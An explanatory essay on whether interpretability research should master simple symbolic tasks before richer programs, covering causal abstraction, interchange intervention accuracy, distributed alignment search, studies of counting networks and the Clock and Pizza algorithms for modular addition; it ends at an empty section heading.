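# Whether interpretability research must exhaust simple symbolic tasks before studying more complex programs

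## What does it mean to match a neural network to a program?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what neural networks do by studying the calculations inside them. One of their methods is to write a short, readable program and test whether the activity inside a network corresponds, piece by piece, to the program's variables. Most of the programs they have matched to networks this way are very simple ones that count, add, or check whether two objects are the same. Some argue that researchers should fully understand these simple cases before attempting programs with more parts, while others argue that the simple cases stop yielding useful insights long before they are fully understood.

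A neural network is a large calculation on lists of numbers. It converts an input, such as a sentence or a row of digits, into a list, passes the list through layers that multiply and add using stored weights, and converts the final list into an output. The numbers in between are the network's hidden activity, and each position in a list is a neuron. A training procedure sets the weights, not the people who build the network, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs on a large set of examples are right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

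Researchers can read every weight and intermediate value in a network, so "hidden" is a slightly misleading word. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but these facts convey no understanding. Millière and Buckner make the same complaint about language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, where they argue that one could write out an entire model as a single mathematical function and still not explain why it gave a particular answer to a particular question. Researchers want a description at the level that the vision scientist David Marr called algorithmic, which is coarser than the individual numbers but finer than a list of inputs and outputs.

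A symbolic program is a description of this kind. It is an explicit procedure that applies stated rules to named variables, as an ordinary computer program does. Neural activity looks nothing like one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, set the two side by side: a linguist draws a sentence as a tree of words, while a network holds the same sentence as a row of decimals with no visible parts. So to claim that a network runs a certain program is to claim a neural-to-symbolic alignment, meaning a tested correspondence between parts of the network's activity and the variables of the program. (The word "alignment" has nothing to do here with making AI systems conform to human values.)

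The key word in that definition is "tested". Weaker evidence is easy to get. A researcher can train a separate model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's hidden activity, and the predictions are often very accurate. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a probe shows that information is present in the activity, but not whether the network uses it. Finding that out requires changing the activity and observing the effect on the output.

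Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. It concerns when a simple high-level causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed low-level one, and scientists have applied it to weather patterns, brains and epidemics as well as to networks. A causal model, for this purpose, is a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of others. A symbolic program fits that description and so does a neural network. An intervention sets some variable to a value by force and lets the rest of the calculation run on. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition for a perfect match as follows:

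τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

Here L is the network, H is the program, x is an input, I←i is an intervention that sets part I of the network to the value i, and τ translates from the network's terms into the program's. On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result, while on the right side, we translate first and then intervene on the program. If the two sides are equal for every input and every intervention, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

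### A worked example: adding three numbers

A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum without error. The network has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. We can see from its behaviour that it adds, but not how, because three numbers can be added in more than one order.

The hypothesis is a program that computes S1 = x + y, stores z in a separate variable w, and then returns S1 + w. On the input [1, 3, 5], the program sets S1 to 4 and returns 9. On [4, 5, 6], it sets S1 to 9 and returns 15. If we replace S1 in the run on [1, 3, 5] with its value from the run on [4, 5, 6] and change nothing else, the program returns 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the sum of either input.

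That operation is called an interchange intervention. The researcher replaces part of the activity on one input (the base, or target) with the activity of the same part on another input (the source), then observes the output. We know the result in advance for the program, but we have to run the intervention to find out what the network does. Suppose a researcher suspects that L3 carries S1. She runs the network on [4, 5, 6] and records the value of L3, then runs it on [1, 3, 5], overwrites L3 with the recorded value and lets the calculation finish. If the network outputs 14, she has some evidence that L3 plays the same role in the network as S1 does in the program.

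If the output stays at 9, L3 made no difference on this pair of inputs. If L3 carried y alone, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. If it carried x alone, the swap would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, but it would also give 12 if L3 carried y + z, since 1 + 11 = 12, so this swap could not distinguish the two. Some pairs of inputs are uninformative. On [2, 2, 6], S1 is 4, the same as on [1, 3, 5], so swapping it in should leave the output at 9 whether L3 carries S1 or has no role at all. Researchers therefore run the test on many pairs. They can also run it on the other neurons, to see whether L1 carries w and whether L2 has any effect. If every variable in the program has a counterpart in the network, the program is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

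Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network outputs what the symbolic program predicts. If 930 of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted, the IIA is 0.93. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) equates a score of 1 on all variables with every possible intervention having the same effect in the network as in the program. Trained networks seldom reach a score of 1 on complicated tasks, so researchers use a graded score.

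Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. Geiger and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that if the base and source are always the same input, each swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to the share of inputs on which the network and program agree. A network can therefore be right on every input and still have low IIA when the base and source differ. The Stanford post describes such a network's solution as good but unsystematic with respect to the program.

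The IIA expected by chance depends on the task. When the answer is only ever true or false, and the two are equally common, a meaningless swap will agree with the program about half the time, so an IIA of 0.5 is no evidence of a match. In the addition example, a meaningless swap would rarely produce the predicted number. IIA also tests a program together with a place in the network and a rule for translating the activity there, so a low score may mean that the program is wrong or that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

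### When no single neuron carries the variable

The addition example assumes that one neuron carries one variable. In trained networks, though, a neuron typically helps represent several things at once, and a variable typically spreads over many neurons. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) report an example in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, where they studied a small recurrent network that had learned to count. Two of its twenty neurons visibly rose and fell with the count, but swapping the values of those two gave an IIA of only 0.399.

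Geiger and colleagues built a miniature case in 2023 that shows how a correct program can fail the test for this reason. The network has two hidden neurons and computes "p and q", with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Calling the inputs x₁ and x₂, its neurons are (rounded)

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. That gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The natural program has one variable for p and one for q. Suppose the first neuron carries p and the second carries q. Take p from the input (true, true) and put it into the run on (false, true): the program now has two trues and returns "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base. They add up to 1.54, which falls short of 1.8, and the network answers "false".

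The program is correct, but treating neurons as the units is a mistake. The weights in this network rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the hidden activity back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly p and the second exactly q. Swapping the first coordinate then has the effect the program predicts.

McCoy and colleagues give the geometric intuition. If the letters A, B and C are encoded as 1, 2 and 3, the pair CA is the point (3, 1), which anyone can read. Stretching and rotating the plane makes the coordinates unreadable to a person, but the points keep their arrangement, and a network can easily undo the transformation.

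Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, looks for the axes. It belongs to a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where": propose a program, then search the network's activity for its variables. DAS searches for a rotation that gathers a variable into a few coordinates, and it performs the interchange intervention there. In the notation of Grant and colleagues, slightly adapted, the swap is

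h_new = Q⁻¹((1 − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source)

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- h_target is the list of hidden values in the run that the researcher is altering, and h_source is the list from the run that supplies the new value.
- Q is the rotation, a square matrix with as many rows as there are hidden neurons. Multiplying by Q re-expresses the activity along the new axes.
- D is a square matrix with ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ones pick out the new axes that are supposed to carry the variable. The 1 in (1 − D) is the identity matrix, so that 1 − D picks out all the other axes.
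- Q⁻¹ reverses the rotation and returns the activity to the network's own neurons.
- h_new is the result, which the researcher puts in place of h_target before letting the network finish.

In the two-neuron case, Q rotates by −20 degrees and D keeps the first axis. Rotating the target activity for (false, true) gives (0, 1), and rotating the source activity for (true, true) gives (1, 1). The formula combines the first coordinate from the source with the second from the target to get (1, 1), then rotates this back to h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. These sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the program does.

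The right Q for a trained network isn't known in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher generates many pairs of inputs, uses the program to work out what each swap should produce, and adjusts Q by gradient descent (small repeated corrections that reduce the error) until the network's outputs after the swaps match those predictions as closely as possible. Only the rotation Q changes, while the network's weights and the program stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps that weren't used in the fitting. Grant and colleagues fitted their rotations on 10,000 swaps and kept 1,000 for validation and testing.

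Some of a network's activity may have no counterpart in the program. The usual formulation, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) restates, assigns activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study to a leftover group of axes. At first, researchers chose the number of axes for each variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which replaces the ones and zeros of D with adjustable values between 0 and 1, so that training determines how many axes each variable gets as well as their directions. The paper applied this method to Alpaca, a large language model. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that translates network activity into the program's variables. Grant and colleagues also tried other invertible linear maps, which need not keep the variables at right angles to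 one another. Matches are easier to find with less constrained maps, so a high score from one is weaker evidence that the network matches the program.

DAS can match a network to a program much better than neuron-by-neuron matching does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on a task psychologists call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious program checks each pair and then compares the two results. For this program, an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of at most 0.60, and the neuron-level alignment closest to the one DAS had learned reached 0.73, while DAS itself reached 1.00. The choice of program also matters. A different program, which stores the first object and leaves all the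 comparing to the last step, also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA under DAS never rose above 0.55, which is close to guessing.

### Simple in which respect?

People who argue over simple and complex cases often have different things in mind, because a case can be simple or complex in at least three independent ways: in its program, its network or its range of inputs.

A program becomes more complex as it gains variables, a longer chain of steps from input to answer, branches (steps that depend on a condition) or memory (values that persist from one moment to the next). The adding program has a short chain and no branches or memory. A program that counts items up and then counts responses down needs a running total and a marker of which phase it is in. Bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those that are out of order, has all four features,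 and its number of steps grows with the length of the list.

How rich a program is depends partly on how much detail one chooses to describe. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write bubble sort as a causal model with infinitely many variables, to allow for lists of any length, and then simplify it in stages. They first drop the individual comparisons and keep only the state of the list after each pass. In the end they drop the passes too, leaving a rule that maps unsorted lists to sorted ones. Each version is a correct abstraction of the one before. So the same network on the same task might match both a simple program and a richer one, and we would learn more about the intermediate steps from the richer match.

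A small program can match a large network. Researchers train some networks from scratch on the one task under study, while others have first learned from enormous amounts of text. In a second 2023 experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues took BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, and fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word ("taxi" and "car", for example). The program has two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. This program is hardly more complex than the one for hierarchical equality, and DAS again found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00.

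People most often overlook the range of inputs on which a program matches a network. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic task of the form "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple comparisons between symbols in the input. The model got 99.7% of test cases right. At one place in the middle of the network, the researchers found activity that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78, which is better than chance but short of a match. They then sorted the inputs by which pairs could exchange this activity without error. One large group consisted mostly of inputs on which "a and b" was false. On those inputs the answer is simply c, so activity that tracks only c looks the same as activity that tracks the answer. When "a and b" is true, the answer is true regardless of c, so the two can differ.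 A program can therefore match a network closely on some inputs and fail on others, and an average score doesn't show which inputs those are.

The tasks mentioned so far combine these respects in different ways:

| Task | Program | Network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | Two intermediate variables | Three layers, trained from scratch | Random vectors standing for objects |
| Word entailment with negation | Two intermediate variables, one branch | BERT, pretrained, then fine-tuned | Sentence pairs that differ in one word |
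| "(a and b) or c" | Three comparisons, then two logical steps | GPT-2 small, pretrained, then fine-tuned | Generated examples |
| Counting | A running count and a phase marker, with memory | Small recurrent networks, trained from scratch | Sequences of 1 to 20 items |

In practice, the program and the kind of input tend to change together. Li and colleagues describe their three test cases as settings of increasing complexity: the logic task, keeping track of who has which object, and recalling facts. The program and the kind of input both change across these cases, so if a method does worse on recalling facts, the trend alone doesn't show which change was responsible. Grant and colleagues write that networks that conform to simple programs tend to do so in "narrow task settings". Narrowness describes the inputs, so their remark doesn't settle whether the same short program would still fit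 if the network had been given a wider range of inputs, or whether a longer program would fit a network trained just as narrowly.

### What "first" could mean

The question whether researchers must exhaust simple tasks before they study richer programs has at least three readings, and they ask for very different things. (A task is exhausted when further study of it would no longer change what anyone believes about how networks solve it.)

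Taken literally, the question is whether researchers must finish every simple task before studying more complex programs. That requirement would be hard to meet because there is no agreed list of simple tasks, and even a single task has no natural stopping point if finishing it means checking every program that might fit. Grant and colleagues note that each program they tested has infinitely many causally equivalent variants. Their counter could, for example, add 1 and subtract it again at every step. A defender of the literal reading would have to say which differences between programs matter, and then show that the list of tasks is finite.

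On a milder reading, researchers need only understand one simple task well before they go further. The simple task then serves as a test of their methods. When the correct programs are few and short, researchers have a fair idea of what a good method should find and can notice when it finds something else. The 2023 DAS paper roughly follows this plan, starting with hierarchical equality in a small network and then moving to BERT. This reading leaves "well" undefined, and much of the practical disagreement is about how much understanding is enough.

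The remaining possibility is that researchers should study simple tasks and complex programs together, in no fixed order, using each to correct the other. McCoy and colleagues come close to this in a single study. They explain their method on small networks that reverse lists of letters, then apply it to other small networks and to seven large language models. On this view, a puzzle in a large model is a good reason to build a small network that reproduces it, and a result from a small network is a conjecture about large ones that researchers should test soon.

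The literal reading would be weakened if researchers could establish something reliable about a rich program while simple tasks still held surprises. Early work on rich programs would count against working on both together if it kept producing false matches that some time spent on simple tasks first would have exposed. The literal reading is already wrong as a description of what researchers have done. The Stanford post cites a 2020 study that applied an early form of causal abstraction to language models judging entailment and negation. Barez and colleagues report that studies of modular arithmetic in toy models, deliberately simplified systems built to help study complicated ones, appeared within a year or two of the first circuit analyses of language models. They also report that by mid-2024 other researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. These researchers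 did not wait for the work on arithmetic to be finished, though that alone does not show they were right to go ahead.

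## What can one simple task teach?

The counting study by Grant and colleagues adapts a task that Peter Gordon used in 2004 to test the numerical abilities of people in Amazonia whose language lacks explicit number words. In the version for networks, the objects are tokens, the symbols that a network reads and writes one at a time. The network receives a start marker, between 1 and 20 demo tokens, and then a trigger. To get a trial right, it must then produce exactly as many response tokens as there were demo tokens, followed by an end marker. The network is trained to predict the next token, and no token stands for "five" or "twelve", so nothing in the data labels the quantities.

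The task has three variants, which differ only in the tokens they use. With a count of 2, they look like this:

- Multi-Object has three kinds of demo token, mixed at random, and a separate response token: D₃ D₁ trigger R R end.
- Single-Object has one kind of demo token and a separate response token: D D trigger R R end.
- Same-Object uses a single token for both purposes: C C trigger C C end.

The researchers left all trials with 4, 9, 14 or 17 demo tokens out of training, then tested the networks on those totals. A network that had memorised a response for each total would fail this test. The networks had still encountered these numbers as running counts during training, though, since any trial with five or more demo tokens, for example, passes through a count of 4. The analysis covers only networks that got at least 99% of trials right.

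Two of the three network designs in the study, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), are recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything it needs to remember about earlier tokens has to be in that list. GRUs and LSTMs update the list by different rules. The third design is the transformer, which most large language models use. At every step, a transformer can look back over all the tokens so far through a mechanism called attention, so it doesn't have to carry everything in a hidden state. The transformers in this study were shallow, mostly with two layers.

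### Three ways to count to two

Grant and colleagues compared the networks with three main programs. The Up-Down program keeps a running Count, which rises with each demo token and falls with each response token, and a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. The Up-Up program also has a Phase variable, but it counts demo tokens and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The Context-Distributed program recomputes the count from the whole sequence at every step, adding 1 for each demo token and −1 for each response token, so it doesn't keep a running count.

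| Token just read | Up-Down: Count | Up-Up: Demo Count, Resp Count | Context-Distributed: sum over the sequence | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | (set by the task) |
| D | 2 | 2, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | (set by the task) |
| trigger | 2 | 2, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | R |
| R | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | R |
| R | 0 | 2, 2 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 | end |

The programs give the same answer on every trial, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it resembles. Interchange interventions can separate them. Suppose the source run has just finished the sequence in the table, and the target run has received one D and will receive one more before the trigger. Without the intervention, the target run ends with two responses. In the Up-Down program, the source's Count is back at 0. If we put that 0 into the target, the next D raises it to 1 and the program gives one response. In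 the Up-Up program, the source's Demo Count is still 2. If we put that 2 into the target, the next D raises it to 3 and the program gives three responses.

The researchers fitted a separate alignment map for each variable and scored each map on whether the network produced exactly the responses and end marker the program predicted.

### A running count in the recurrent networks

The table shows the IIA for the main variable of each program, first under a rotation and then under a general linear map, which can stretch and tilt the axes as well as turn them.

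| Network and variant | Up-Down Count, rotation | Up-Up Demo Count, rotation | Up-Down Count, linear | Up-Up Demo Count, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 0.946 | 0.481 | 0.991 | 0.917 |
| GRU, Single-Object | 0.908 | 0.606 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| GRU, Same-Object | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| LSTM, Single-Object | 0.989 | 0.409 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
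| LSTM, Same-Object | 0.958 | 0.860 | 0.992 | 0.985 |

When the demo and response tokens are distinct, both designs match Up-Down much better than Up-Up under the rotation, and the Phase variable scores about as well as the Count. The networks therefore seem to use one quantity both to count up the demo tokens and to track how many responses remain. A state reached by counting up to 7 has the same Count as a state with 7 responses left, and the researchers can exchange it between them.

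Studying single neurons would not have revealed this, since the best direct neuron swaps reached an IIA of only 0.399. In a Multi-Object LSTM with twenty neurons, a linear map that gathered the count into a single direction reached 0.826. Activity along this direction moves in nearly whole steps as demo tokens arrive. It moves one extra step at the trigger, then back two at the first response, which leaves it at the right value. The Up-Down program leaves the Count unchanged at the trigger, so the network differs from the program at that point. The IIA doesn't reflect this difference because the researchers made swaps only at demo and response tokens.

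The Same-Object variant caused the most trouble. Under a rotation, the GRU's match to Up-Down fell from 0.946 to 0.370, although the network still solved the task and the quantities were the same. *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count* (Grant, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this failure in smaller GRUs. The paper pointed out that a network could solve this variant by copying the sequence token for token, without any explicit notion of quantity, and concluded that the match to a counting program did not emerge there.

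The linear map suggests a different reading. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so it can fail to isolate a count that the network does hold. Suppose that two neurons store the count and the phase (0 before the trigger, 1 after it) like this:

h₁ = count + phase

h₂ = phase

A network could work well this way. Suppose the target run has a count of 5 in the demo phase, so its neurons are at (5, 0), and the source run has a count of 3 in the response phase, so its neurons are at (4, 1). Swapping in the source's h₁ gives (4, 0), a count of 4, but the program predicts 3. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a swap along any other single axis would also change h₂ and disturb the phase. A linear map can use h₁ − h₂ as its first coordinate. That coordinate is 3 in the source, and swapping it gives (3, 0), as the program predicts. Grant and colleagues sketch a hypothetical network in which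 counts from the two phases overlap similarly, though they don't claim that the Same-Object GRUs work like this.

With a linear map, the Same-Object GRU matches Up-Down at 0.991, but it also matches Up-Up, at 0.974 for the Demo Count and 0.981 for the Resp Count. The map is flexible enough to separate the count from the phase, but also to define one variable partly in terms of the others. The scores are so close that they no longer show whether the network keeps one count or two. The linear map result is therefore good evidence that the Same-Object GRU holds usable information about quantity, which the rotation had missed, but much weaker evidence about the program that uses it.

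LSTMs lost much less on this variant. They still matched Up-Down at 0.958 under a rotation, but their match to Up-Up also rose, to 0.860. Even on a task this small, the finding about one variant changed between versions of the 2025 study. An earlier version reported that Same-Object LSTMs, like the GRUs, failed to match any of the programs.

General linear maps don't fit every program that solves the task equally well. The researchers wrote a fourth program that solves it, Increment-Up, which always travels a distance of 20 during the response phase and adjusts its step size to do so. It takes two steps of 10 after two demo tokens, and five steps of 4 after five. In the one Multi-Object GRU and one Same-Object GRU they tested, Increment-Up scored worse than Up-Down even under a linear map. Limiting each variable to a single dimension also restores some of the difference between programs.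 In the Multi-Object GRU, the Count then scores 0.944 and the Demo Count 0.758, though the two programs' scores stay close in the LSTMs. But with even more flexible maps, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports near-perfect IIA even for untrained networks with random weights.

A high score under a rotation can also mislead, because a swap combines parts of two runs and may create a state that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, whose first author also led the counting study, gives a simple geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if the later calculation ignores the difference, but misleading if the unnatural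 state activates a pathway that ordinary runs don't use and that happens to produce the predicted answer. An IIA of 0.99 therefore shows that we can control the network's responses as though it had a Count, but it is less conclusive about how the network produces them when nobody intervenes.

### Why the transformers start again at every step

The transformers solved the same task without a running count. When the researchers looked for the Up-Down Count in the two-layer Multi-Object transformers, the IIA was only 0.127. They then tried a much cruder intervention. At a response token, they replaced the entire hidden state after the first layer with the state from a different point in another sequence. In a recurrent network this would replace everything the network had stored, and it would carry on from the other sequence's count. The transformers kept to their original behaviour in 0.964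 of trials. (A high score here means that the swap made no difference, so it counts against a stored count.)

To keep a running count, each position in a transformer has to take the count from the position before it and add or subtract one. But a layer works on all positions at once, and each position can read only what the others held at the end of the previous layer. At the start, only position 0 has its count. Position 1 can read that count and update it in the first layer, but position 2 needs the updated value, so it can't compute its count until the second layer. The count advances by one position per layer, and Grant and colleagues prove by induction that reaching position t this way takes at least t layers. A transformer with two layers therefore can't keep a running count this way over a sequence of twenty tokens.

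This also explains why they made the swap after the first layer. Information passes between positions only through attention, and these networks have two rounds of it. If one position built up a count in the first round and passed it to the next position in the second, the count would have to be present between the rounds, where the swap made almost no difference.

The proof assumes that each new count comes from the one before it. Attention can avoid that requirement by combining all the earlier tokens in one go. For a single layer, its output is a weighted average:

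output = (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here vᵢ is what token i contributes and sᵢ is the weight that the current position gives it. If demo tokens push the sum one way and response tokens push it equally far the other way, the top line reaches zero when there are equal numbers of each. The researchers tested this on a one-layer transformer that had no information about position, using a simplified task without the start marker or the trigger. They added the contribution of an extra demo or response token directly to the calculation and could move the network's stopping point with 100% accuracy.

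The results for the two-layer transformers were less clear. These networks did have information about position, and in the standard task the trigger's position reveals the count, so a network can get the answer without adding anything up. To block this shortcut, the researchers trained another set of transformers on sequences with filler tokens scattered among the demo tokens. The variable that holds each incoming token's value in the Context-Distributed program scored 0.935 in these networks, compared with 0.800 in the ones trained without filler, so the original transformers had probably been using position at least part of the time.

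The layer argument applies to shallow transformers, and a deeper network has more layers in which to keep a running count. A language model that writes out its steps can also store an intermediate result in its own text and read it back. Grant and colleagues say they are unsure whether the transformers' way of counting reflects a general tendency to avoid running counts.

### Numbers with soft edges

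In an ordinary program, changing a variable from 4 to 17 is no harder than changing it from 4 to 5. In the Multi-Object GRUs, swaps worked less well when the numbers were larger and when the two counts were further apart. The scores fell smoothly, with no sudden drop at a particular number. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded, meaning that they behave only approximately like symbols, and how closely they do so depends on the values involved.

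Practice may account for some of this. A trial with 20 demo tokens passes through every smaller number, so the running count reaches 1 on every trial but reaches 20 on only about one training trial in sixteen. The swaps used to fit the rotation were also weighted towards small numbers, so part of the decline may come from the alignment map rather than the network. Small GRUs could solve the task, but larger ones had higher IIA and less graded counts. Children's counting is similar in that those who can count out very small sets often fail with larger numbers they can already recite.

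The researchers also tracked IIA during training. In the Multi-Object GRUs, it began to rise and levelled off at about the same times as task accuracy, especially in the larger networks. If the networks had first learned separate responses for separate cases and only later unified them into a single count, IIA would have lagged behind accuracy. Grant and colleagues think the result fits the idea that networks are biased towards simple, unified strategies early in training.

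The relation is looser than these curves suggest. In 2024, Grant and colleagues found that in GRUs with twenty neurons, IIA often started to rise before accuracy did and frequently kept changing after the network had mastered the task.

### Predicting the result from the task

A researcher who knew only the task would have had little basis for predicting which of the three programs a network would use, since each is correct and a few lines long. Which program it used turned out to depend on the type of network. For the transformers, a researcher could have ruled out a running count from the number of layers, but only by reasoning about how transformers work, and would still not have known what the network does instead.

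The effect of using a single token would have been even harder to foresee. In hindsight, one possible reason is that distinct demo and response tokens show the network whether to add or subtract, while a shared token forces it to use the phase at every step. This might encourage the network to store the count and the phase in a tangled form. Nobody has tested this explanation in these networks, and it doesn't account for why the LSTMs performed so much better than the GRUs.

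Small changes to the rule can also change how recurrent networks encode numbers, even when the sequences they receive up to the trigger look the same. Grant (2025) showed this in *Model Alignment Search* by training networks on two further versions of the task. In one, the correct number of responses is the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and in the other it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. After five demo tokens, the original task calls for five responses, the remainder version for one and the rounding version for six. To compare two networks, he fitted a rotation for each and moved activity from one into the other to test whether the second could use the first one's numbers.

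Each of these networks learned only one task, and only from correct examples, so the warning by Grant and colleagues about narrow task settings applies to their own results. They add that symbolic rules are often useful descriptions but shouldn't be treated as complete. The counting networks partly support this caution, since their variables were graded even under these favourable conditions.

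## Can a simple task be exhausted?

One group produced most of the counting results, and one of its findings changed between versions of the same study. That may only mean that few people have worked on the task. Modular addition is a fairer test of whether a simple task can be exhausted, because several groups have studied it since 2023 and some have described it as fully reverse-engineered.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 9 + 7 = 4. The network receives two numbers and has to output their modular sum. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 possible input pairs, so a researcher can test the network on all of them.

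### Adding by turning round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for modulus 113. The network quickly memorised those pairs but kept failing on the rest. It started to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned.

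They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. The clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 sits at 270 degrees and 7 at 210 degrees. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number as a cosine and a sine, which makes 9 the pair (0, −1) and 7 the pair (−0.87, −0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum. Writing A and B for the two angles:

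cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (0)(−0.87) − (−1)(−0.5) = −0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1)(−0.87) + (0)(−0.5) = 0.87

The pair (−0.5, 0.87) lies at 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate c, at angle C, as cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

Numbers next to the right answer score almost as high as it does. On this clock, 3 and 5 both score 0.87, and with a modulus of 113 the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network separates them by adding scores from several circles. Suppose a second circle puts successive numbers 150 degrees apart. On that circle, 3 and 5 score −0.87, so their totals over both circles are 0, while 4, the right answer, has a total of 2. The best wrong answers are now 2 and 6, with totals of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied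 relied on five circles, each with its own spacing, or frequency.

Their evidence was unusually thorough for a claim of this kind. The formula, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced those scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. They concluded that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and it is hard to think of what further evidence they would need for that network.

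### A second way to do the same sums

Within six months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found similar networks that solve the task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they named the procedure above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. The midpoints of 9 and 7 and of 10 and 6 both lie inside the clock face towards 8 o'clock, while the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 2 o'clock. On a clock, all three pairs add up to 4, and every pair that does has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This takes only something like an absolute value, which simple neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply features of one input by features of the other, which a transformer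 can do through attention.

The shortcut fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 11 and 5 add up to 4 on the clock, while 12 and 6 add up to 6, but both pairs have the same midpoint. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. Extra circles help here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

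Researchers can also use this weakness to tell the two procedures apart. In the Pizza procedure, the signal for the right answer weakens as the inputs get further apart, because their midpoint moves closer to the centre. The Clock's score for the right answer doesn't depend on that distance. In a network whose attention the researchers had fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

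Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention tended towards the Pizza, and those with more tended towards the Clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to use the Clock. Near the boundary between the two, a network could apparently use some of its circles in one way and some in the other. Many networks didn't use circles at all. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Most of the networks in the study therefore solved the task in ways that the paper left for later work. These figures don't estimate how common circles are in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately varied the attention and, in some runs, the width.

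These findings refuted the broader claim that Nanda and colleagues had discovered how networks in general do modular addition, but not their account of their own network. That network does behave like a Clock, so studying it more would not have exposed the error. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza by changing the attention.

### From clock hands to card shuffles

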